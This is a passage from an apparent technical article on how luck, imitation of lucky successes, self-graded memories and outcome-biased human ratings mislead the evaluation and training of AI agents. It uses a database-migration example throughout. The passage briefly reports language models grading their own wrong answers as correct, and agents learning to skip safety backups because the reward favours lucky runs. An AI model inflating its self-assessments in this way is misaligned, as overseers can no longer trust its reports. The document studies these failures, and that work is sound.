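Some situations can't be restored. A real customer remembers the first conversation, a large trade changes the price of the next one, and an email can't be unsent. The migration is also difficult, because restoring the database after a failure requires a copy from before the migration, which the agent failed to make. To replay the decision, the tester has to make that copy beforehand.

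Developers can build a simulator instead, but if its failure rate is wrong, more replays will only increase confidence in the wrong answer. Simulated users are also a weak substitute for real ones, as the online-retail tests showed.

The other option is off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would do from records of another. As *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains, it normally assumes that nobody can run the new policy. The classical method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce:

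J(π_new) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ, where wᵢ = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ)

The environment's probabilities cancel, so the tester doesn't need to know how often migrations fail. Suppose the records come from an agent that skipped the backup half the time, and the new agent always skips it. Each recorded skip gets a weight of 2 and each backup a weight of 0. The weighted average is the correct 0.45, but the tester needs about 520 records to match the precision of 255 replays. If the old agent always made a backup, no weighting can help, because the records contain no skips.

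The weights become unmanageable in long episodes. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each of 50 recorded actions, the episode gets a weight of about 9,100 and can outweigh thousands of others. With language models, the products run over individual tokens, so small differences compound quickly. *OTROPE* (2026) also points out that companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal the probabilities. Doubly robust estimators add a model that predicts outcomes, so that the weights only have to correct its errors.

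*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* tested these methods on four sets of agent tasks, including WebShop and ALFWorld. The weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Importance sampling tended to rank policies in the wrong order, with an average rank correlation of −0.61, and the doubly robust estimator averaged −0.15. The paper's alternative trains a network on the records to predict what the agent will see next, then lets the new agent act inside that simulation. Its rank correlation averaged 0.82 and was positive in all six comparisons. However, five of those comparisons covered only five policies each, all versions of one agent with more or less random behaviour mixed in.

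These methods score whole policies, so they could help a developer choose between two agents but wouldn't show which step of an episode went wrong. The learned simulation also can't reveal a kind of loss that never occurs in the records.

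## Training on runs that succeeded

Replay requires many runs for each decision and an environment that the tester can reset. A less demanding way to train an agent is to let a model attempt a large set of tasks, keep the runs that succeeded, and train the agent to imitate them by predicting the recorded actions. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so it needs no critic and no advantages.

Training only on successful runs is called rejection sampling fine-tuning, and *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as a standard way to train language-model agents. In *Marathoner* (2026), a strong model, Kimi K3, attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three agent programs. The developers kept the 40,820 runs with a successful task reward and trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on them. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), training GLM-4.6 on unfiltered runs cut its average benchmark score from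 0.405 to 0.205, while training it on filtered runs raised the score to 0.421.

Sorting whole runs into good and bad is crude, though. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* manually checked 20 runs and found that at most 24% of the steps in failed runs were mistakes, so its method has a language model mark which steps are worth imitating. Successful runs can also contain mistakes, such as a skipped backup, and a filter that checks only the result leaves those mistakes in the training data.

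### What imitation does to the policy

Suppose each run either succeeds or fails. Q(s, a) is then the probability of success after action a, and V(s) is the probability of success before the agent chooses. By Bayes' rule, a model that imitates the successful runs perfectly takes action a with probability

π₊(a | s) = P(a | s, success) = π(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s).

Actions that succeed more often than average become more likely, and the others become less likely. The effect on the migration agent depends on which runs the developer counts as successes.

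Suppose the agent skips the backup half the time, and the developer keeps only runs that score 1.0. This filter discards every run with a backup, because those runs score 0.9. In all the remaining runs, the agent skipped the backup and happened not to need it. A policy trained on these runs always skips the backup, and its average return falls from 0.675 to 0.45.

If the developer keeps runs that score at least 0.9, the filter discards only the 2.5% of runs that lost the data. Of the rest, 0.475 / 0.975 = 48.7% skipped the backup. Training on them improves the agent only slightly, to an average return of 0.681. Each further round multiplies the odds of skipping by 0.95, so it takes about 90 rounds to bring skipping down to 1%. With the stricter filter, further rounds can't reduce skipping, because the agent no longer makes any backups to imitate.

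### Asking for a high return

A related method keeps all the runs. The Decision Transformer, for example, learns from recorded runs to predict each action from the situation and the return that followed. The developer then specifies a high return, and the model produces the actions that went with such returns in the recorded runs.

In the migration example, a model asked for a return of 1.0 always skips the backup and earns 0.45 on average. When asked for 0.9, it always makes a backup and earns 0.9. Asking for 0.9 therefore gives the developer a higher average return, but the developer has to know the odds to see that.

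Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrated the problem with a gambling task. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average, and one of them pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The training records come from a player that chooses at random. Among the runs that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third won that gamble. A model trained on these records and asked for a return of 1 therefore takes the gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17.

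More data can't fix this. The model is supposed to learn how often each action preceded a return of 1, and with infinite data it would learn that exactly a third of those returns followed a gamble. The records also include the lost gambles, but under a different return, so they don't affect what the model does when asked for a return of 1.

Paster and colleagues prove when such a request works. With enough data, the model reliably achieves a requested result z if and only if conditioning on z leaves the environment's odds unchanged:

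P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, z)

A return of 1.0 fails this condition in the migration. When the agent skips the backup, the migration works 95% of the time, but it works in every run that scores 1.0.

Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each run's return with an average over similar runs:

1. One network sorts the runs into clusters. Its training rewards clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalises clusters that help a second network predict how the environment responded.
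2. A third network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. The policy learns to predict actions from the situation and this average return.

For the migration, ideal clusters would separate the runs with a backup, which average a return of 0.9, from those without, which average 0.45. The highest return a developer could then ask for is 0.9, and the model would make a backup. ESPER's clusters must contain no information about the environment's luck, whereas counterfactual credit assignment (CCA) needs a summary of later events that contains no information about the agent's action.

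On the gambling task, ESPER earned the maximum of 1.0, while a Decision Transformer earned at most −0.02. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where the only reward is 1 for building a tile worth 128, ESPER scored 0.81 and the Decision Transformer 0.57. Conservative Q-learning, a strong method that learns action values, scored 0.70. Increasing the data from 5% of the records to all 5 million steps helped ESPER but not the Decision Transformer.

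ESPER needs a network that can predict the environment reasonably well. Its first step trains two networks against each other, which makes training sensitive to its settings. Like a critic, ESPER also can't account for a loss that isn't in the records.

### When imitating success is safe

Russo seems to reach the opposite conclusion, proving that exact imitation of successful runs never lowers the success rate. The core of the argument follows from the formula for π₊. If the agent uses the new policy for one decision and the old policy afterwards, its chance of success changes by

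Σₐ π₊(a | s) Q(s, a) − V(s) = Var(Q) / V(s),

where Var(Q) is the variance of the success probabilities over the old policy's actions. A variance can't be negative, so the change can't be either. Russo shows that the success rate also doesn't fall when the agent uses the new policy throughout.

The same formula shows why progress can be slow. Suppose two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the agent picks each equally often. One round of imitation raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible gain. Russo proves that the relative improvement at each decision equals the χ² divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy moved. A developer can therefore compare the old and new models on the runs already recorded and, if they barely differ, conclude that the new model has barely improved.

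The two papers don't contradict each other, because the guarantee covers only the definition of success used in the filter. If success in the migration means a score of 1.0, skipping succeeds 95% of the time and backing up never does. By that definition, always skipping improves the success rate from 47.5% to 95%. It is worse only in average return, which the filter doesn't measure.

The theorem about requested results concerns whether the agent will get what the developer asked for, while Russo examines whether it will do better than before. With the filter at 0.9, every run the agent imitates kept the data safe, but the trained agent still loses the data in 2.4% of runs, slightly better than the original 2.5%.

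A filter can also match the average return exactly. Russo rescales the returns to between 0 and 1 and labels each run a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the migration, the rescaled return is (G + 10) / 11.

| Runs imitated | Share of skips afterwards | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 50% | 0.675 |
| Each run with probability (G + 10) / 11 | 48.9% | 0.680 |
| Runs scoring at least 0.9 | 48.7% | 0.681 |
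| Runs scoring 1.0 | 100% | 0.45 |

The threshold of 0.9 slightly outperforms the exact method, which makes thresholds tempting. A threshold can separate good options from bad ones more sharply than the average return does, but one set too high mostly selects for luck. Russo illustrates this with 100 options. One reliably returns about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but their returns are often close to 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the reliable option passes 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%. With a threshold of 0.99, the reliable option passes only 1.5% of the time and the volatile one about 6%, so imitating the runs that pass makes the agent worse.

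*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that repeating the exact method converges to the best policy among those that use only actions the starting policy already takes, so an agent that never makes backups will never learn to make them. Convergence can also be very slow. In the migration example, it takes about 110 rounds to reduce skipping from 50% to 1%. If only one migration in a thousand fails and a failure loses 1,000 points, it takes about 5,100 rounds, even with perfect knowledge of the odds.

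When a sample happens to contain no failures, GRPO favours skipping, so imitation can do less harm. If eight migrations all score at least 0.9, the filter keeps all eight, and imitating them makes the agent, on average, no more or less likely to skip.

The guarantee also assumes that all the runs pursued the same goal. Developers sometimes reuse a run that missed its goal by relabelling it as a success at whatever it did achieve. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that training on relabelled runs amounts to averaging the agent's policies for all its tasks, then reweighting the actions as in the formula for π₊. The reweighting helps, but the averaging can do more harm than the reweighting can undo. In an example with two tasks, the agent's reward fell by about 13%. Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that repeating the procedure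 can make the agent worse each time, and that larger models or more data don't solve the problem.

### Lessons and memories

Some agents learn from past runs without training, by writing lessons or storing old answers and reading them before the next task. These notes can reflect luck. In the two-tool experiment described earlier, sessions that read a lesson about a chance failure of the better tool chose the worse one 11.6% of the time.

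Nakayashiki had the models write their lessons with instructions adapted from ReasoningBank, a published memory system with separate instructions for successes and failures. The fresh session had a log of 180 to 365 past runs of each tool, so the lesson added no information about the tools.

The lesson had this effect only when combined with a reported failure. After a successful run, a session that read the same lesson chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. After a failed run, a session that read a lesson written from a success did so 0.4% of the time.

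Lucky successes did much less harm. After the worse tool happened to work, sessions with the matching lesson chose it again 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for sessions with an irrelevant note. One possible reason is that the instruction for failures tells the model to work out why the run failed, which implies that something was wrong with the run. Some of the lessons recommended switching tools after an error, and the readers applied this to their first choice in the next run.

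The result is only partly reassuring for the migration, because the log contained ample evidence against the worse tool. An agent that has no such log and has skipped three backups without trouble might well write a lesson that backups waste time. The experiment didn't test a reader without the log.

The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the better one had failed, while Qwen 3.8 Max chose it 39.1% of the time. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

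Nakayashiki tried two changes to the writing instruction. Asking the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the average rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Giving the same instruction after both successes and failures, with an explicit option to change nothing, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither change helped every model, and Mistral Large 4 still chose the worse tool 15% to 18% of the time. All the failures in the experiment were uninformative, so these instructions might stop an agent from noticing that a tool has really broken.

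Raw scores in an agent's memory can mislead it too. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changed one feature of an agent's stored history at a time. Swapping the scores of different actions changed the agent's later decisions, but moving each action together with its score to another place in the record did not. In a task where the agent planned a series of experiments, the swapped scores led it to explore the wrong options and lowered its final result, even though it was also collecting new measurements. These swaps were deliberate, but an agent has no obvious way to tell a swapped score from a lucky one.

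Outside a test, an agent may have no reliable score to store in memory, so it often grades itself. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. These grading errors aren't luck, but they have a similar effect because the memory records a success that the agent's work didn't earn. They also don't average out. In training, luck varies with each new attempt, but an agent with a memory can reuse the same wrong score many times.

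Regrading the answers with a stronger model helped little because it tended to make the same mistakes. GPT-5.4 raised the correlation between the stored scores and the truth from 0.22 to 0.32, while a checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. Asadolahi and colleagues also tested a method that lowers suspicious scores without knowing the right answers, on a benchmark where agents turn questions into database queries. The method reached 56.9% accuracy, compared with 54.0% for an agent with inflated, self-graded memory and 52.4% for one without memory.

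Memory can also make an agent's results less repeatable. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) tested two memory-based methods repeatedly, with the tasks in different orders. Learning from memory could amplify the noise already in the evaluation, and the agents' improvement depended heavily on task order. The paper suggests that vague task descriptions contribute, because they let agents write plausible advice that doesn't apply, such as recommending a programming interface when only a browser is available.

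### Picking the best of many runs

A developer can also imitate only the best-scoring of several runs at each task, which works like a very high threshold. If the migration agent skips the backup half the time, the best of eight runs is a lucky skip 99.4% of the time. Even if the agent starts by skipping only 5% of backups, imitating the best of eight runs raises that to 32% after one round and about 95% after the next.

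Luck has a similar effect when developers choose between whole agents or prompts. Suppose 16 versions of a prompt each solve exactly half of all possible tasks, and a developer tests each version on 16 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, and the top-scoring version will look about 22 points better than it is, on average. With 256 tasks per version, that gap shrinks to about 5.5 points.

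*Valuing Winners* (2026) defines the winner's curse for a selected option as the difference between the option's estimated and true averages. An option with an inflated estimate may still be the best one. In that case, the developer loses nothing by choosing it, but will overestimate how well it will perform.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the average size of the error when the test items are new and the scores are roughly normally distributed:

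overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

e is the standard deviation of the noise in each candidate's score, s is the standard deviation of the true differences between candidates, and κ is the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per candidate. κ is about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. The error is largest when the candidates are equally good, because the choice then depends only on luck.

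Hu and Tang had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model generated four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test items. With 16 test items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 items the program had never used. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

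GEPA, an established program for improving prompts, showed the same problem with 16 items:

| Task | Improvement on the selection items | Improvement on unused items |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Classifying bank customers' requests | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| School maths | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

Several stricter statistical rules for accepting changes did no better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored higher, and on some tasks they did worse. Using more items gave better final prompts on the question task but not in maths.

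A more dependable remedy is to test the first and final versions on items that weren't used in the selection. With 64 such items, Hu and Tang removed the average bias in the reported improvement and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. They didn't study agents, but they expect a larger winner's curse when the runs themselves are random.

There also have to be enough fresh tests to include the failures that matter. If one migration in twenty fails, 64 new runs without a backup have a 96% chance of including at least one failure. If one in a thousand fails, the chance is only 6%.

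## How results sway human raters

Developers also ask people to judge an agent's runs, either to score them directly or to train a reward model that predicts such judgments. Unlike a program that checks only the final database, a person who reads the record can notice that the agent skipped the backup. But the record normally includes the outcome, and knowing it can bias the rating in two ways.

Suppose a rater reads that an agent skipped the backup before a migration and lost the data. Hindsight bias makes the rater think the loss was easier to foresee than it was, and perhaps put the risk at 10% instead of 5%. Outcome bias makes the rater think worse of the decision because the data are gone, even if the rater accepts that the risk was 5%. If the migration goes well, both biases make skipping the backup look better.

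### Judging the odds after the fact

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of real but unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group didn't learn which outcome had occurred. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

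Students who didn't know the result gave the British a 33.8% chance of beating the Gurkas, while those who had read of a British victory gave them 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in all of them the reported outcome seemed more likely to those who had read it, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The result also changed which facts seemed important. Students who had read of a British victory gave more weight to the fact that the officers had learned caution from early defeats, and those who had read of a Gurka victory gave it slightly less.

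In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as if they didn't know the result. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who didn't know it. In a third, students who knew the result had to guess what uninformed students had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. This task is the closest to rating an agent, because the rater has to work out how things looked to someone who didn't know the result.

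On average, learning a result roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If the same happened with the migration, a rater would put the risk at about 9% after a failure and just under 3% after a success. The expected return from skipping the backup would then seem to be −0.03 or 0.71, when it is actually 0.45. Both are below the 0.9 for making a backup, so hindsight bias of this size wouldn't make skipping it look like the better choice. But skipping it would seem a much worse mistake after a failure than after a success.

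Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of d = 0.60 (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers). The form of the question also seems to matter. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of what they had expected shifted towards the result, but they rated the result as less foreseeable after learning it.

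### Judging the decision when the odds are known

Baron and Hershey told their raters the odds, so that any effect of the outcome on the ratings wouldn't depend on misjudged odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Students rated the thinking behind this decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had known the same things either way.

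Four of the five experiments used rating scales of this kind:

| Raters | Decisions | Scale | Average gap between good and bad results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Medical | −3 to 3 | 0.7 |
| 41 | Medical | −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0, depending on the type of case |
| 40 | Gambles for money | −30 to 30 | 9.9 |
| 29 | Medical | −30 to 30 | 2.9 |

The gaps are between 5% and 17% of the full scale. They might have been larger if each rater had seen only one version of a case. In the first experiment, raters gave both versions the same score 46% of the time, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

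The gambles are the cleanest test because a roulette wheel decided the result, so raters couldn't suspect the decision maker of knowing more than they did. A man who preferred an 80% chance of $300 to a certain $200 got an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Raters also rated turning down the riskier option about 5 points higher if the gamble would have lost than if it would have won. A developer who shows raters a replay of the action the agent didn't take may therefore introduce a second source of bias.

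In the fourth experiment, raters also predicted the physician's future competence. Baron and Hershey had told them that other staff performed the operation and that the physician had no say in who did. Competence ratings were still 3.4 points higher (out of 100) after good results, even when raters who thought results should count were excluded. One participant explained that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

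In the fifth experiment, the unlucky person made the better decision. Students imagined a partner drawing a card from one of two decks. A red card won $20 for each of them. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the partner drew red from the unknown deck, switched to the half-red deck and won again. In another, the partner drew black from the unknown deck, switched and lost again. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which is evidence that the unknown deck has fewer red cards. Yet of the 29 students who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let that partner choose for them and 1 became less willing. For the loser, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

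### A larger replication

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 online participants and registered their plan before collecting data. Each participant read only one version of the case, which is closer to how people usually come across decisions, and had to answer questions about the facts correctly before rating the decision.

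| Who decided | Operation succeeded | Operation failed | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Aiyer and colleagues calculated that the original effects for this case were 0.53 and 0.21. The two designs aren't strictly comparable, but the difference fits the idea that results sway raters less when they see both versions. If so, someone who rates several runs of the same migration side by side may be less biased than someone who rates a single run. That advantage might be lost if the rater judges the other runs against the best-looking result.

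Both studies also asked participants whether they should take the outcome into account. In the original study, seven of the eight students who answered this question said no. In the replication, the average answer was between 4.1 and 4.5 on a scale where 5 means "definitely yes". Only 44 people said that the outcome shouldn't count, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), with d = 0.64 and a wide interval from 0.21 to 1.08. Participants answered after giving their ratings, so some may have been defending those ratings. Others may have understood "the outcome" to include the risks the physician had to weigh. Still, developers shouldn't assume that raters share their view of what a rating is for.

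Hiring more raters for each run won't remove the bias, because a lucky result sways them all in the same direction. The replication found the bias in averages of more than 170 people each. Rating more runs helps, since luck varies from run to run, but the average then depends partly on how often an action succeeds, however bad its failures are. A rating scale also limits the penalty for a disaster. Suppose raters judged migrations purely by their results, giving 3 for a fast, clean one and −3 for a lost database. If skipping the backup lost the database 5% of the time, it would average 2.7. The agent would then learn to skip the backup if raters took off more than 0.3 points for the time it takes.

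### When a result is fair evidence

Raters can argue that they should consider the result because they rarely know everything the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey accept this argument and give the space-shuttle accidents as an example. Their experiments were meant to rule out this reason by telling participants everything the decision maker knew, although Baron and Hershey admit that some participants may not have believed that the physician knew nothing more.

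Raters can learn more from a surprising result than from an expected one. Suppose, as before, that a damaged index causes every failed migration and is present in 5% of databases. Half of all agents scan for the damage and skip the backup only if they find none, while the other half skip it without scanning. The rater sees that an agent skipped the backup but not whether it scanned. Before the result is known, the chance that it scanned is 48.7%. A failed migration lowers that chance to zero, while a successful one raises it only to 50%.

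So the reply justifies marking an agent down after a rare failure, but not marking it up after an ordinary success. The surgery experiments can't show whether raters marked decisions down for bad results or up for good ones, because neither study included a group that rated the decision without being told a result, as Aiyer and colleagues point out.

The reply is also weaker for AI agents than for physicians. A physician's impression of a patient may never reach the file, but an agent's record includes what it read and did, so a rater could check whether it ran the scan. The result is still useful if the record is too long to read closely, or if the rater doesn't know how often migrations fail. A log of many migrations would give a much better estimate of the failure rate, though.

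### Coaches, managers and chief executives

People whose jobs depend on judging performance also react to luck. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, studied when professional basketball coaches change their strategy. A team that wins by one point is hardly better than one that loses by one. Price writes in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that narrow winners and narrow losers have almost the same winning percentage over their previous five games, and again over their next five. But across more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win.

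The university's own account, BYU News's *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, reports a larger difference, with changes after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses, an increase of about 33%. It attributes about one extra loss per team per season to these hasty changes.

A coach might still learn something from a narrow loss that the score doesn't show. Opponents' free throws allow a stricter test, because a coach has almost no influence on how many go in and betting markets can't predict it. When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up. This is good evidence that coaches respond to pure luck, but the response is small.

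An earlier working paper by Lefgren and colleagues (2011) reported the same pattern among American football coaches. Meier and colleagues (2023), in *Replication*, confirmed the basketball result and found the same pattern in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football. In some cases, the pattern has weakened over time.

Football clubs in Europe seem to judge their managers in a similar way. Van Ours (2025), in *For What It's Worth*, studied 264 managers who lost their jobs mid-season in the top English, French, German, Italian and Spanish leagues. He measured how well a team had played using expected goals, which estimate how likely each shot was to go in, given its position and type. He also accounted for how far the club had fallen short of bookmakers' predictions over the season. In all five leagues, with both held constant, a club that had won fewer points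 in its last three matches was more likely to replace its manager.

After changing managers, clubs whose recent points had been no better than their play deserved won 0.24 to 0.42 more points per match. Van Ours attributes this to luck returning to normal, not to the new manager. Developers who change an agent after an unlucky run can likewise mistake a return to normal luck for an effect of the change, which is why replay tests also re-run the original action. Van Ours also suggests that clubs may have sensible reasons to act on results, since they have to satisfy supporters and others who don't think in expected goals. Developers with impatient customers might have similar reasons.

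Economists have asked whether companies pay chief executives for luck, such as a rise in the whole industry's share prices. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) argued that they do, and that executives manage to bend the pay-setting process in their own favour. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, start from the same model:

company performance = executive's actions + sensitivity × observable luck + unobserved noise

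They first estimate how strongly each company's share returns follow its industry and the market. They count the part of the return that this relationship explains as luck and the rest as skill. They then test how pay changes with luck, and whether pay changes less when luck is bad. The "skill" part still contains unobserved noise, so it includes some luck, as does the remainder that Sakib called "not pure skill".

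Earlier researchers had concluded that executives gain more from good luck than they lose from bad. Daniel and colleagues found no such asymmetry in data from 1992 to 2014, using more than 200 versions of the analysis. They reproduced the earlier finding with the earlier method, but it disappeared after small changes to the method and didn't hold for 2002 to 2014. The newer test concerns only whether good and bad luck affect pay equally, so it doesn't contradict Bertrand and Mullainathan's finding that pay follows luck.

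The difference would matter for an agent. Raters who rewarded good luck in full but barely punished bad luck would encourage it to gamble, just as a grader would if it scored a lost database 0 instead of −10.

### Blaming a lucky machine

In all these studies, people judged other people. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) tested whether people judge machines the same way. Its 513 online participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company, or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence", and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Then either a dry season left many people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. Each participant read one of the twelve combinations and rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis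 deserved.

Participants' judgments depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on the result. But the effect of the result on blame depended on whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. The human and the company got more blame when harm occurred than when it was avoided by luck, at least when they hadn't known about the pollution. The robot got less blame when harm occurred, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. They suggest that once people have fallen ill, participants look for a human who is really responsible and so blame the robot less.

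They also warn that an agent learning from such feedback could come to prefer riskier situations, because it would get the mildest criticism when it did harm. The evidence for this is weak, as the experiment used a single story. The difference between harm and luck for the robot was barely significant when it knew about the pollution (p = .047) and not significant when it didn't (p = .078). Blame also differs from a quality rating, since a rater could blame the developer for a lost database and still give the agent the lowest score.

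None of the experiments described here measured either bias in people paid to rate AI agents' episodes. The closest match is the surgery replication, whose participants were online workers scoring a short written case. Professional raters may read records more carefully, follow written guidelines and see many runs of the same task, and any of these could change the size of the bias. The surgery results are a good reason to expect outcome bias in professional ratings, but its size, and perhaps even its direction when people judge machines, would have to be measured in the raters' actual work.

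### What reduces the bias

Telling people to ignore the result is easy, but the evidence on whether it works is contradictory. Fischhoff's instruction reduced the effect of knowing the result on estimated odds only from 10.8 points to 9.2, which could be chance. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants estimated how likely the actual outcome had been, first with the result in mind and then as if they didn't know it. Their average estimate fell from 58.9% to 49.2%, about as much as hindsight usually adds. Giving the first answer may have made it easier for them to see that the second should be different. Both experiments measured estimates of probability, so neither shows whether an instruction would make ratings of decisions fairer.

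Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and others in which drawing attention to a decision maker's intentions before the rating reduced outcome bias. Baron and Hershey recommend reviewing a bad result from the decision maker's point of view at the time. They doubt that awareness of the bias is enough. Some of their raters said that results shouldn't count and believed they had ignored them, but were swayed anyway.

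**Hiding the result** is more dependable, because raters can't react to something they don't know. It removes the whole 10.8-point shift in estimated odds, since Fischhoff measured that shift against a group that hadn't learned the result. The surgery experiments had no such group, so they give no equivalent figure for ratings. In the migration, the developer could end the record just before the command that starts the move. Longer tasks are harder to cut, because the agent knows the result of each step when it takes the next. The rater would need a separate record for each important decision, containing everything the agent had seen up to that point. Hiding the result also discards the fair evidence that a rare failure provides, and this loss matters most when the record leaves out part of what the agent knew.

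**Rating before the reveal** keeps that evidence. The rater scores the decision, then sees the result and explains any change. The first score must be locked, because people misremember their earlier judgments. Fischhoff describes a study in which students estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't.

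**Listing other possible results** is meant to remind raters that things could have gone differently, but a list alone seems to do little. Fischhoff's students all saw four possible outcomes and gave each a probability, yet reporting that one had happened still raised its probability by 10.8 points. Asking raters to explain how each alternative could have come about is more demanding and might work better. For the migration, telling raters that 5% of such moves fail would also help, because it leaves less room for hindsight bias. It wouldn't be enough to prevent outcome bias, since raters in the surgery experiments knew that 8% of patients die and still marked the physician down when a patient died.

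## What reward models learn from comparisons of trajectories

Human raters are too slow and expensive to judge every run that training produces, so developers often train a reward model, usually a neural network, on a sample of their judgments. In the most common version, a rater sees two runs and picks the better one. A reward model fitted to these choices can learn the raters' outcome bias. It can also favour lucky runs because the fitting method relies on a theory of what people compare when they choose.

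### How the fit works

The raters never write down any rewards, so the developer has to work backwards from their choices. Let u(σ) be whatever quantity the rater compares, where σ is a run or a short segment of one. The usual assumption is that the rater picks σ₁ over σ₂ with probability

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(σ₁) − u(σ₂)))).

Two equally good runs each win half the time, and a lead of 3 wins about 95% of the time. The training program adjusts the reward model r̂ until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, by minimising

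loss(r̂) = −Σ log P(chosen run ≻ rejected run | r̂).

The developer still has to decide what u is. Most work assumes partial return, the sum of the rewards in the segment:

u(σ) = Σₜ rₜ

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that this rewards bad decisions with lucky results, such as buying a lottery ticket that wins. They propose regret, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available:

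regret(σ) = Σₜ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)], with u(σ) = −regret(σ)

V\* and Q\* are the value and action value under the best possible policy. The third candidate, change in expected return, compares the agent's prospects at the end of the segment with those at the start:

u(σ) = Σₜ rₜ + V\*(s_end) − V\*(s_start)

In the migration, the best policy always makes a backup, so V\* is 0.9 at the start and 0 once the task is over.

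| Run | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a backup | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Skipped, migration worked | 1.0 | 0.45 | +0.1 |
| Skipped, data lost | −10 | 0.45 | −10.9 |

The run that skipped the backup and got lucky has a higher partial return than the run that made the backup, 1.0 to 0.9. The backup run has lower regret, 0 to 0.45, and the difference would be the same if the data had been lost. Change in expected return ranks the runs in the same order as partial return here, because both runs start from the same situation and continue to the end.

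Suppose the segment stops just before the migration runs, and the 0.1 penalty for a backup arrives immediately. Partial return still favours skipping the backup, by 0 to −0.1. But the change in expected return favours backing up, because an agent with a backup can expect 1.0 from the migration and an agent without one can expect 0.45. Counting the penalty, the change is −0.45 for skipping and 0 for backing up. This measure differs from negative regret by the luck term from *Skill or Luck?*, calculated with the best policy's values. The two agree here because chance has not affected the outcome before the migration runs, so the luck term is zero.

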